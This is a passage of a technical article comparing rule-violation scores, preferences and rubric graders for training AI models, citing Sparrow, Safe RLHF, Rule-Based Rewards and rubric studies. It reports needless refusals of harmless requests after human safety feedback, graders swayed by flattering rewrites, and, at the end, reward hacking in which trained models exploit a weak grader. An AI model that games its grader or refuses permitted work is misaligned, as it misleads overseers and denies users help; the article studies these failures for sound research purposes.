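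Pairwise preferences also expose raters to harmful text, since a rater who compares two harmful responses has to read both. If ten people each compare a different pair from a set of five responses, four people read each response. A single violation score takes one reader per response, while checking all 23 rules in groups of five takes five readers if each group goes to a different rater.

### When a rule changes

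Developers often revise their rules after raters have finished. In the index fund example, the developer first decided that hints count as financial advice, then added an exception for users who ask what people usually do. If each rule has its own score, neither change affects the scores for the other 22 rules, as long as raters judged each rule independently.

Even some of the scores for the revised rule can be reused. A new exception can make a violation acceptable, but not the reverse, so raters only need to recheck responses marked "break" or "unsure". If those make up 16% of the 5,000 responses in the budget, rechecking them takes 17 hours and costs about $330. Scoring all 5,000 against the revised rule would cost $2,100. When a rule becomes stricter, raters recheck the "follow" and "unsure" responses instead, which usually costs more because most responses follow the rule.

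| Change | With a score for every rule | With overall preferences |
|---|---|---|
| New rule | Score every response on that rule | Find the pairs it affects and compare them again |
| New exception | Recheck "break" and "unsure" | Find the pairs the old rule may have decided |
| Stricter rule | Recheck "follow" and "unsure" | Find the pairs the new wording could reverse |
| Rule dropped | Ignore its scores | Find the pairs it may have decided |
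| New order of priority | Combine the existing scores differently | Compare again wherever the rules conflict |

An overall preference doesn't record which rule, if any, decided it. A rater might prefer C to A because A gave financial advice or because C was clearer. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that in legal work, preferences are harder than rubric scores to break down into reusable criteria.

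However, the developer doesn't have to discard every preference. A change to the financial rule is unlikely to affect a choice between two soup recipes. The developer can search for prompts about money and have raters compare only those responses again, although the search will miss some cases, such as a conversation about divorce that turns to savings. Ticked reasons would help find these cases. They add 9% to the time per comparison, but may still take less time than starting again. Preferences on a named criterion, such as clarity, also remain usable when a rule about something else changes.

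In either format, the developer should store the exact wording of the rule or question with each judgement. Otherwise, after two or three revisions, nobody will know which version a rater was applying.

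## Training on violation scores and preferences

A developer who has collected both kinds of judgement can train two reward models. The preference model gives each response a score with no fixed range, and the rule model gives the probability that the response breaks each rule. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so the developer has to decide how far, if at all, a very useful response can make up for a broken rule.

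The developer can put off that decision by using the judgements to select examples for the model to imitate. Glaese and colleagues first trained Sparrow to imitate the responses that raters had picked as best, plus responses from well-rated probing dialogues in which the model broke no rule. Imitation alone lowered the violation rate, but it makes no use of the responses that raters rejected, whereas reinforcement learning can use both reward models to score any response the language model writes.

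### Adding the scores

In reinforcement learning, Sparrow's reward for a response was

reward = preference score + (sum of the 23 rule scores) / 23 − penalties

A rule score is the rule model's estimate of the probability that Sparrow follows the rule, so higher is better. The penalties are small for long responses and large for badly formatted ones. Preference and rule scores have different ranges, so training first normalises each by subtracting its running average and dividing by its standard deviation.

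Sparrow also uses the reward models after training. It writes eight responses to each message, four of them with evidence from the web, and shows the user the one with the highest value of

σ(r − r_average) × (q_1 × q_2 × … × q_n)^(1/n)

Here r is the response's preference score, r_average is the average preference score on a validation set, and q_i is the probability that the response follows rule i. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first factor is the probability that raters would prefer the response to an average one. The second factor is the geometric mean of the q_i.

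Both formulas average over all the rules, which dilutes a single violation. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.01 of following the financial rule and a probability of 1 of following the other 22. This table compares it with a response that probably follows every rule:

| How the 23 rule scores are combined | One rule at 0.01, the rest at 1 | All 23 rules at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.96 | 0.98 |
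| Geometric mean | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Product | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Lowest score | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The plain mean barely separates the two. The geometric mean separates them more, but a modest advantage in preference can still outweigh an almost certain violation. Suppose response C, which explains index funds and suggests an adviser, follows every rule and has an average preference score. Its total is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Response A, which tells the user to invest everything now, breaks only the financial rule, so its preference score is multiplied by 0.82. If raters would choose A over C more than about 61% of the time, A's total is above 0.61 × 0.82 = 0.5, and the user sees A.

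Taking the lowest rule score would prevent this, since A's total could never exceed 0.01. But a single false alarm would then give a good response a low total. A response that breaks three rules would also score no worse than one that breaks only the worst of the three.

Normalisation changes these numbers during training. When a rule score falls from 1 to 0.01, the reward falls by 0.99 / (23 × the score's standard deviation). Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for the rule on threats, because the model rarely makes them, and 0.3 for the rule on claiming feelings. The reward then falls by 0.86 for a threat and 0.14 for a claim to have feelings. Without normalisation, it would fall by 0.04 for either.

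So normalisation makes violations count for more, but in this example it also makes the penalty for violating a rarely broken rule six times as large. That may be sensible for threats, but it would be harmful if the model often broke a rule such as the one on medical advice, because the penalty for each violation would then be small. The standard deviations also shift as the model improves, which changes the penalties during training. A developer can control the penalties by fixing the scale in advance and choosing a weight for each rule.

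### Whether the rule scores helped

Glaese and colleagues trained several versions of Sparrow to find out what the rule scores contributed. They varied the reward (preference scores alone, or preference and rule scores together) and the conversations used in training. They trained some versions only on ordinary conversations and others on provocative ones as well, which came from human probers and from a language model prompted to list questions of a given type, such as "medical" or "legal".

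Training on preference scores alone made responses more popular with raters but also made violations more common. Adding rule scores or provocative conversations reduced violations. The version trained with both had the lowest violation rate, and raters still clearly preferred it to the original model. None of these versions used web evidence or picked from several responses, so neither can explain the improvement.

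The finished Sparrow, which uses both, broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing dialogues. That figure leaves out "unsure" ratings and relies on the probers' own judgments. It is also an average over rules, and training did not reduce violations of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice or legal advice. Dilution may be part of the reason, since one bad rule score out of 23 does little to lower the overall score of a persuasive medical answer, but the experiment doesn't test this.

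### Setting a limit instead

Adding the scores treats a constraint as a criterion, because enough usefulness can always offset a violation. Training can instead set a limit on violations and make the model as useful as possible within it.

Dai and colleagues call their version of this Safe RLHF. A reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness gives each response a reward R. The cost model described earlier gives it a cost C, which is above zero if the response is harmful. Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible response, so the researchers limit the average instead:

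maximise the average of R, subject to (average of C) + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d as a safety margin. Suppose nine responses have a cost of −2 and one has a cost of 10. The average is −0.8, so with d at 0 the model meets the limit even though one response in ten is harmful. With d at 1, the average plus d is 0.2, so the model no longer meets the limit.

To enforce the limit, training uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is the current price of harm. Each round has the following steps:

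1. The language model responds to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The training program updates its running average of the costs and adds d to get J, the amount by which the model exceeds the limit.
4. It changes the multiplier to λ × e^(αλJ), where α is a small positive number. The price rises when the model is over the limit and falls when it is under.
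5. It adjusts the language model to favour responses with a high value of (R − λC) / (1 + λ). The division keeps the size of the adjustments steady and doesn't affect which response scores higher.

If λ is 1 and α is 0.1, a J of 2 raises the multiplier to 1.22 and a J of −2 lowers it to 0.82. Now give response A a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and response C a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. This table shows R − λC for each:

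| Multiplier λ | A: invest all of it now | C: explains index funds, suggests an adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

When the penalty for harm is low, training favours A. If the model then gives too much advice like A, the penalty rises above 0.5 and training favours C instead. The developer sets how much harm to allow and doesn't have to guess the right penalty.

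An average cost of −1 means little to anyone outside the project. A rule model would allow a clearer limit, such as an average violation probability of 1% for the financial rule. The theory that Dai and colleagues build on permits several limits at once, although they used only one. If each of Sparrow's 23 rules had its own limit and multiplier, good behaviour on 22 rules couldn't lower the penalty for breaking the other, so dilution would disappear. The probabilities would have to be accurate for the prompts used in training, and 23 multipliers would probably be harder to tune than one.

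### Results from Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B and ran three rounds of data collection and training. From the second round, they added prompts researchers wrote to attack the latest model. On test prompts that mostly concerned safety, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model's response to the original's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

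The researchers then compared the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but GPT-4 still judged the resulting responses worse than those from Safe RLHF.

This doesn't prove that a fixed penalty weight is worse in principle. If the multiplier eventually settles at 1.4, training with a fixed weight of 1.4 from the start would have pursued much the same goal. In practice, adjusting the multiplier during training lets developers find the weight in a single run, and the weight can be high while the model is still harmful and lower later.

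Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cost model needed both comparisons of harm and safety labels. The safety labels set the cost model's zero point. Without them, the multiplier can't adjust to the costs, and the method reduces to penalizing cost with a fixed weight. The researchers also replaced the cost model with an ordinary classifier of safe and unsafe responses, an approach they attribute to Sparrow. The classifier was much less effective at reducing harm.

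A likely reason is that a classifier gives nearly the same score to two clearly harmful responses, so training gets little information about which is less harmful, while comparisons provide it directly. The result is evidence against relying on two-level violation scores alone. It may not apply to Sparrow's rule model, which judges 23 specific rules, because this classifier made one broad judgement. A severity scale might also show which response is less harmful, but the experiment didn't include one.

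### Separate or single preferences

Safe RLHF requires raters to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. To test whether this was worthwhile, Dai and colleagues had raters give a single overall preference for responses from the first round. Agreement between raters was 61.65% for the single preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety judged separately. When the researchers checked a sample of the judgements, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones but less than 80% of the single ones. A model trained on the single preferences became noticeably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

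Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with their larger dataset and three versions of Alpaca. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before training:

| Model | Helpfulness, single | Helpfulness, separate | Harmlessness, single | Harmlessness, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
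| Alpaca 3 | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate judgements did better in every row, although the gain in harmlessness for Alpaca 1 is negligible. But Ji and colleagues also trained the two sets of models differently, using ordinary reinforcement learning for the single preferences and a Lagrange multiplier for the separate ones, whose cost model also learned from safety labels. The results support the combined method but don't show how much of the gain comes from asking two questions. Combining the separate reward and cost scores with a fixed weight, and using the same training algorithm as for the single preferences, would have come closer to isolating that effect.

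Ji and colleagues also checked whether the cost model's zero point matched human judgments of safety. Raters graded the safety of responses, with grades of 3 or lower counting as unsafe. A cost of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, at the boundary between unsafe and safe. Anyone who trains with a limit needs a check like this, because a misplaced zero would make the multiplier enforce the wrong standard.

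### Changes to the limit

Later projects have kept the separate reward and cost models, but some have changed how they enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier for models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several other variants. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both are attractive for rules about serious harm, because the average cost can be acceptable even when a few responses are terrible. SafeDPO trains the language model directly on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation, so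 a developer could in principle adjust it without retraining the model.

### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

All of these methods assume that it's worth collecting more than one kind of judgement. HelpSteer2-Preference offers a direct test of scores against preferences, because its raters gave both for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each and tested them on RewardBench:

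| Training data | Overall | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for five qualities | 92.4 | 94.0 |
| Scores for helpfulness only | 93.0 | 94.6 |
| Preferences, ignoring strength | 91.5 | 90.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted preferences | 93.7 | 94.3 |

The best model trained on scores and the best one trained on preferences differ by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on a test of 2,985 questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the feedback matters less than using all the information in it, including the strength of preferences.

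Training on helpfulness scores first and preferences second gave the best result in the table. The researchers then raised it to 94.1 by moving the model's parameters further in the direction the second stage had moved them. The gain from combining the formats is small, probably because they contain mostly the same information. The strength of a preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' helpfulness scores.

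RewardBench tests only whether a reward model can rank two responses, so it does not measure the main advantage of scores, which is that they have a fixed meaning. The model trained on scores predicts values from about 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The best preference model's scores on the same test ran from −33.5 to 2.7 and have no fixed meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend models trained on scores for filtering data by an absolute standard, and preference models for reinforcement learning.

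The test also covers helpfulness, not rule violations. Helpfulness scores and preferences measure nearly the same thing, so they could replace each other here. A violation score for the rule on financial advice measures something that an overall preference may miss completely, so this result isn't evidence that preferences can replace violation scores.

### Yes or no on a stated principle

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA later moved closer to violation scores in *RLBFF*, where they train a reward model to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as clarity or accuracy. They had the model judge one response at a time because people more often review one thing than compare two, and because comparisons suffer from position bias. They allowed two possible answers instead of five because raters would struggle to agree on the difference between "concise"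 and "very concise".

Nobody collected these yes/no answers from raters directly. The researchers started with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written reviews per response. They then turned the reviews into judgements:

1. A language model listed the principles that each review mentioned, quoted the passage that supported each one, and said whether the response satisfied it.
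2. The researchers removed principles whose quotation didn't match the review, along with general verdicts on helpfulness.
3. They removed the 13.8% of principles that a response only partly satisfied, since reviewers may mean different things by "partly".
4. They kept a principle only if every other reviewer of the response had mentioned something similar.

The last step was by far the strictest. About 33,000 training examples remained out of 1.2 million principles. A looser standard of similarity kept 95,000 examples and a stricter one kept 11,000, but both produced worse reward models. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126, and their majority verdict matched the extracted judgement in 88.9% of cases.

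The table compares the resulting reward model with a preference model trained on the same prompts and responses:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Principles, with a suitable one for each part of the test | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Principles, with "accuracy of information" throughout | 81.9 | 70.9 |

Much of the clear lead for yes/no judgements in the middle row comes from telling the reward model what to look for. For each part of the test, the researchers gave it the principle that best described what that part measured, while the preference model had no such help. With one fixed principle, the lead on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0. Being able to specify the principle is still a real benefit of rules, since a developer usually knows which rule matters and an ordinary preference model cannot use such an instruction.

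Wang and colleagues also used principles to train a language model, Qwen3-32B. For each prompt, the reward model scored the responses on one principle, which was not shown to the language model. This avoids dilution, because no other scores enter the average. On Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult requests, the trained model scored 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the preference model and 44.0 before this training. This comparison also favours principles too much, because the reward model that applied them could reason at length before answering and took over a hundred times as long as the preference model, which gave its score immediately.

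Most of the principles are criteria, such as clarity and relevance. Discarding partly satisfied principles would also be risky for constraints, because the doubtful cases are often the most important ones for a rule model to learn.

### What comparisons cannot identify

Whitfill and Slocum's earlier result, that comparisons alone can't always identify the best language model, has a short proof using only two models and two prompts. Suppose Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a drug dose, Model 2 writes the better birthday poem, and the models are otherwise identical.

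Two developers might agree on which dose answer and which poem is better, but one cares more about the dose and the other about the poem. The first should choose Model 1, and the second should choose Model 2. But if each collects comparisons that reflect their preferences, they get identical data. Any training method that uses only this data must give both developers the same model, which is wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because each one is between two responses to the same prompt.

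Whitfill and Slocum also prove that training can always find the developer's preferred model if raters give enough accurate answers about how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The training itself changes very little. The difference between the two responses' scores should match the amount w that the rater gave, so the loss becomes

loss = (r_better − r_worse − w)²

Five raters gave more than 25,000 such amounts for pairs of responses from two public datasets. They estimated that each judgement took roughly 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison, but this was not measured. The payments were hypothetical, and people might name different sums if they had to pay. To correct for some raters naming higher sums than others, the researchers divided each rater's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts.

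Whitfill and Slocum then trained on the amounts and, separately, on plain comparisons. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model. In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which whole model they preferred. In the second, a reward model supplied artificial judgements. The third used the real amounts to train a chatbot. The table covers the first and third:

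| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model that the rater prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Chatbot gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each case weighted by its amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Chatbot beats GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

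The first row is the most convincing because it measures what the theorem is about. The chatbot's results also fit the argument. Training on amounts didn't make the chatbot right more often overall, but it did better where raters cared most and worse on style. These gains are small, and both chatbots were weak. In the simulated experiment, training on amounts gave a 50% higher average reward, but that experiment used exact amounts, which human raters never give.

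### Whether this is an argument for violation scores

Whitfill and Slocum don't claim that a developer should therefore collect violation scores, and they also reject ordinary rating scales.

The proof also applies to violation scores. Suppose Model 1 no longer recommends a dangerous dose, and Model 2 no longer recommends an index fund. In each case, one score changes from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". A developer who cares more about drugs and one who cares more about money would get the same scores, so neither could use them to choose between the models. A severity scale would rank the dangerous dose as worse, but it wouldn't show how many bad investment tips are as serious as one bad dose.

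Violation scores can still solve the problem if the developer decides how much weight to give each kind of violation. The scores measure how often each model breaks each rule. In the theorem, the best model is the one the developer prefers, so it is reasonable for the developer to set these weights. Asking raters how much they would pay is another way to get weights, and probably a better one for small differences in quality that no rule covers.

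The theorem assumes that preferences are continuous, which means that a tiny change in a model can't suddenly reverse its ranking. A strict limit breaks this assumption. If a developer refuses to release any model with a violation rate above 1%, a model at 1.01% is unacceptable however useful it is. This developer needs to know which side of the limit each model falls on. Comparisons and amounts can't show this because they have no zero point, but violation scores can, provided that the conversations are typical of ordinary use.

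The developer could therefore use violation scores to enforce the limit and ask raters for amounts only when both responses follow the rules, such as response C and a clearer version of it. If the raters are right about the extra time, adding amounts to all the comparisons in the earlier $3,300 budget would cost about $200 to $330.

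## Giving the rules to a model to grade

The rules, exceptions and examples that a developer writes for raters already make up most of a prompt for a language model. Many developers now give that text to a grader, a language model that applies the rules in a rater's place. A grader can check every response that the model being trained writes during reinforcement learning. When a rule changes, the developer edits the prompt, and the grader applies the new version from the next response on.

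People still write the rules, label a small reference set of responses by hand, and check the grader's answers against those labels. The best-documented early example is OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards. Mu and colleagues designed the method because earlier graders used principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave what counts as harm up to the grader.

### How Rule-Based Rewards work

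OpenAI's policy called for three kinds of response. The model should refuse some requests with a brief apology, decline others more gently (for instance when a user mentions self-harm), and answer the rest. The researchers then built the reward in six steps:

1. **Write propositions.** These are yes/no statements about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or criticizes the user's request. Models classified such narrow statements more accurately than they rated a response against the whole policy.
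2. **Define ranking tiers.** If the model should refuse, a short, polite refusal ranks highest, a judgmental one lower, and a response with disallowed content lowest. If the model should answer, refusing is a fault.
3. **Label a reference set.** The researchers labelled the propositions by hand for 518 responses, then revised the grader's prompts until its answers matched the labels well.
4. **Turn the answers into features.** The grader gives a probability of "yes" for each proposition. Multiplying the relevant probabilities estimates how likely the response is to belong to each tier. Each response ends up with 18 to 23 numbers, called features.
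5. **Generate comparisons.** For each of about 6,700 prompts, a model writes four responses to order. For a request it should refuse, these are an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with disallowed content. The tiers already give the ranking, so nobody has to compare them.
6. **Fit the weights.** Each feature φ gets a weight w, and the reward is

total = preference score + w_1 × φ_1 + … + w_N × φ_N

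The weights are the ones that minimize the average of this hinge loss over the comparisons:

loss = max(0, 1 + total_worse − total_better)

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each kind of response are enough.

The method therefore uses both formats. The propositions are judgements of single responses, like violation scores, and the rankings determine how much each one counts. Suppose a preference model likes direct answers, and the only proposition is "The response tells the user what to do with the money". The tiers put response C above both A and B. The last three columns show the totals for three possible weights:

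| Response | Preference score | Probability of "yes" | w = 0 | w = −2 | w = −3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: invest all of it now | 3 | 0.99 | 3.00 | 1.02 | −0.17 |
| B: most people in this position buy one | 2 | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.60 | −0.24 |
| C: explains index funds, suggests an adviser | 1 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| **Average loss** | | | 2.50 | 0.91 | 0 |

Fitting gives a weight of about −3.2, so no one has to guess it. This improves on Sparrow's reward, in which the penalty for a violation depended on the number of rules and how much their scores varied. The rule is still not a strict limit, because a more persuasive version of A with a preference score of 5 would total 1.83 and beat C.

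### Results against human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared the method with two baselines. One used only data about helpfulness. The other added ratings from people who had worked with similar safety instructions for months. Members of the research team then judged the responses without knowing which model wrote them. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the first two columns:

| Training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 |
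|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over human feedback is well outside the margin of error, but the lead over the helpful-only model is not. Only 70 of the 353 prompts called for a refusal, so this test was unlikely to show what the rules added. A larger test used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, to grade responses to 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. The classifier passed 85.7% of responses from the helpful-only model, 95.2% from the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards and 98.8% from the model trained with human feedback. The rules made the model safer, and human feedback made it safer still but also led it to refuse many harmless requests.

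Those needless refusals came partly from a mistake in the human data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless request in the test. Raters had been told to collect varied responses, but not how often to include a refusal as a bad example, and only a third of the harmless requests had one. The researchers then replaced one of the less-than-ideal responses to every harmless request with a refusal and retrained the model. The table shows the results for this retrained version. More careful collection might have narrowed the gap further, so the result is better evidence about two ways of running a project than about graders and raters in general. Still, the grader lowers the model's reward for a needless refusal as soon as one appears in training, whereas the researchers found the fault in the human data only after a full training run.

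The method also depends on a capable grader. From the smallest to the largest of four models, average accuracy on the propositions was 44% (worse than chance), 68%, 75% and 94%. In training, larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same. Mu and colleagues expect the approach to be harder to apply to tasks such as essay writing, where quality doesn't break down easily into propositions.

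### Rubrics written for one prompt

Rule-Based Rewards apply the same propositions to every request of a given kind. A rubric written for a single prompt can list what a good answer to that prompt contains. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each rubric item has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a mark for whether the response met the criterion.

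Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for training. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labelled each item by importance. If c_j is 1 when the response meets item j and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

reward = (sum of w_j × c_j) / (sum of w_j)

The weights were 1.0 for "essential" items, 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for "pitfall", an error that the response should avoid. In another version, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. This usually worked better than the sum. The table shows HealthBench scores for a small model after training with different rewards, all of them single scores from a grader:

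| What the grader had | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The response only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A model shown a good answer can apparently write rubrics about as useful as those people write. A fixed list of general items, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. But in the main experiments GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the gain on HealthBench may come from learning what that grader accepts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over using an overall score was at most 7%, compared with 31% on HealthBench.

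The weighted sum also turns a constraint back into a criterion, because a response can break the rule and make up the lost points on other items. A rubric for the index fund question might have four items: explains what an index fund is (essential), mentions the risk of loss (important), mentions fees (optional), and avoids telling the user what to do (pitfall). Response C meets the essential item and avoids the pitfall, so it gets 1.9 out of 2.9, or 0.66. A response that covers all three topics but tells the user to buy gets 2.0 out of 2.9, or 0.69.

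Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) address this in *RUBAS*, with rubrics for AI agents that can use tools such as email and file storage. If an agent breaks a criterion marked as strict, its score for that whole dimension, such as the safety of its tool use, becomes a penalty. Ordinary programs check every criterion except whether the agent refused. Training with these rubrics cut the average risk score of one model, Qwen3-8B, from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for a simpler rule-based reward. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the two results were closer, at 24.8% and 26.4%. The experiments tested the system only as a whole, so they don't show how much the strict criteria contributed.

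### Checklists that become preferences

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) combines the formats in the opposite order from Rule-Based Rewards. It starts with scores for single responses and ends with pairwise preferences:

1. A language model reads an instruction and several answers of varying quality, then lists the ways an answer could fail. Each becomes a yes/no question with an importance weight.
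2. A grader scores two new answers from 0 to 100 on each question, 25 times, and the scores are averaged. Where code can settle the question, such as how many commas a text contains, a program checks it too.
3. The weighted average decides which answer is "chosen" and which is "rejected".
4. Training uses only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one question.

The researchers tested the result on five benchmarks, and only training with checklists improved the model on all five. On InFoBench, which measures how many requirements an answer meets, the score rose from 78.1 to 84.1. Training with the same grader but no checklist lowered it to 76.1, which is good evidence that the checklist helped. The paper's title overstates the result, though. A conventional reward model reached 83.5 on InFoBench, and another did much better than checklists on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.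 Three of the five benchmarks also measure how well answers meet explicit requirements, which favours training with checklists.

### Rubrics from the crowd

In these projects, experts or models decide what a good answer contains. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI project, instead asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four responses to a contested prompt, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. They then rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 items remained.

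The full dataset keeps items that contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, under one item the model should avoid religious commentary, and under another it should provide Islamic context. The core version keeps up to four compatible items per prompt and is easier to use, but Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it favours the dominant views among their participants.

In the full version, an item's weight is proportional to its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. An item that 16 people rated +5 therefore gets the same weight (5 × 2 = 10) as an item that only its author rated, at +10 (10 × 1 = 10). A developer might reasonably want the view of 16 people to count for more.

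To test the rubrics, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. The response with the higher rubric score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The full version of the rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core version on 76%. These figures are modest, but the new responses were all versions of one that people already liked, and the participants often disagreed. The main benefit is that a developer can see why a response scored well, and can drop an item to see whether the ranking changes. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) try to get the same benefit from existing preferences by distilling a trained reward model into a readable rubric.

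### How often graders agree with people

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated HealthBench's check of its grader, GPT-4.1, against a sample of the 60,896 grades that physicians had given. It measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", which is 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707, almost the same as the 0.709 that HealthBench's developers had reported.

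A grader's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) measured both for judgements of whether a response committed a particular violation. The grader agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). On that task, replacing a rater with the grader would reduce consistency very little.

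High overall agreement can hide a higher error rate on one kind of verdict. For *ShellBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday tasks, people rechecked 278 yes/no verdicts by GPT-6.1 Sol and agreed with 89.9% of them. They confirmed 94% of its passes but only 80% of its fails. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but just 10 of 17 fails. A developer who trained an agent on those verdicts would sometimes penalize it for safe behaviour.

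Prompt-specific rubrics can improve agreement. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Labels*, gave each of 3,489 prompts its own safety rubric, with an average of 4.5 possible harms. Each harm comes with exemptions, such as discussing a concept objectively. A response is unsafe if it commits any of the harms and no exemption applies. The table shows how often three graders agreed with human labels on 236 responses:

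| Grader | General safety prompt | Detailed policy for the type of harm | Rubric for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.2% | 84.8% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.5% | 82.6% | 89.4% |

The middle column shows that a detailed policy with definitions and boundaries barely helped. Graders did improve when they were given a rubric that worked out in advance what the policy meant for the particular prompt. Hy3, one of the three graders, also wrote the rubrics, which may have made them easier for it to apply, but the other two improved by 5 and 9 points. People mainly had to review the rubrics, and experts approved 251 of the 252 they checked.

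### Graders that fall for style

A developer can have a grader compare two responses or score each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested which format makes graders easier to mislead. They recorded which of two responses a grader preferred, then had another model rewrite the loser to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. The rewritten response won in about 35% of cases when graders compared the pair, and in 9% when they scored each response separately.

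In another test, both responses followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style, so they should have tied. Scores given to each response separately tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Graders that compared the two responses declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed ties.

Part of the explanation may be that a seven-point scale is too coarse to register small differences, whether real or superficial. That would be a drawback when choosing between two good poems, but it helps when checking a rule. Even so, when an assertive response had broken an instruction, the better response still received the better score, while comparisons became much less accurate.

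Tripathi and colleagues therefore recommend single-response scores for tasks such as instruction following. They tested four open models with at most 72 billion parameters, all much weaker than the graders of late 2026, so a developer should repeat the test before relying on the exact figures. For the financial rule, the developer can easily do this by rewriting response A in a warmer and more confident tone and checking whether the verdict on it changes.

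### Half-met items

A grader that is accurate on ordinary responses can become unreliable once a model trains against it, because training rewards whatever the grader wrongly accepts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this on medical and science questions. They trained one set of models with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies then checked the results. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the items that the training grader had newly marked as met and calculated what share all three checkers rejected:

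| Training grader | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

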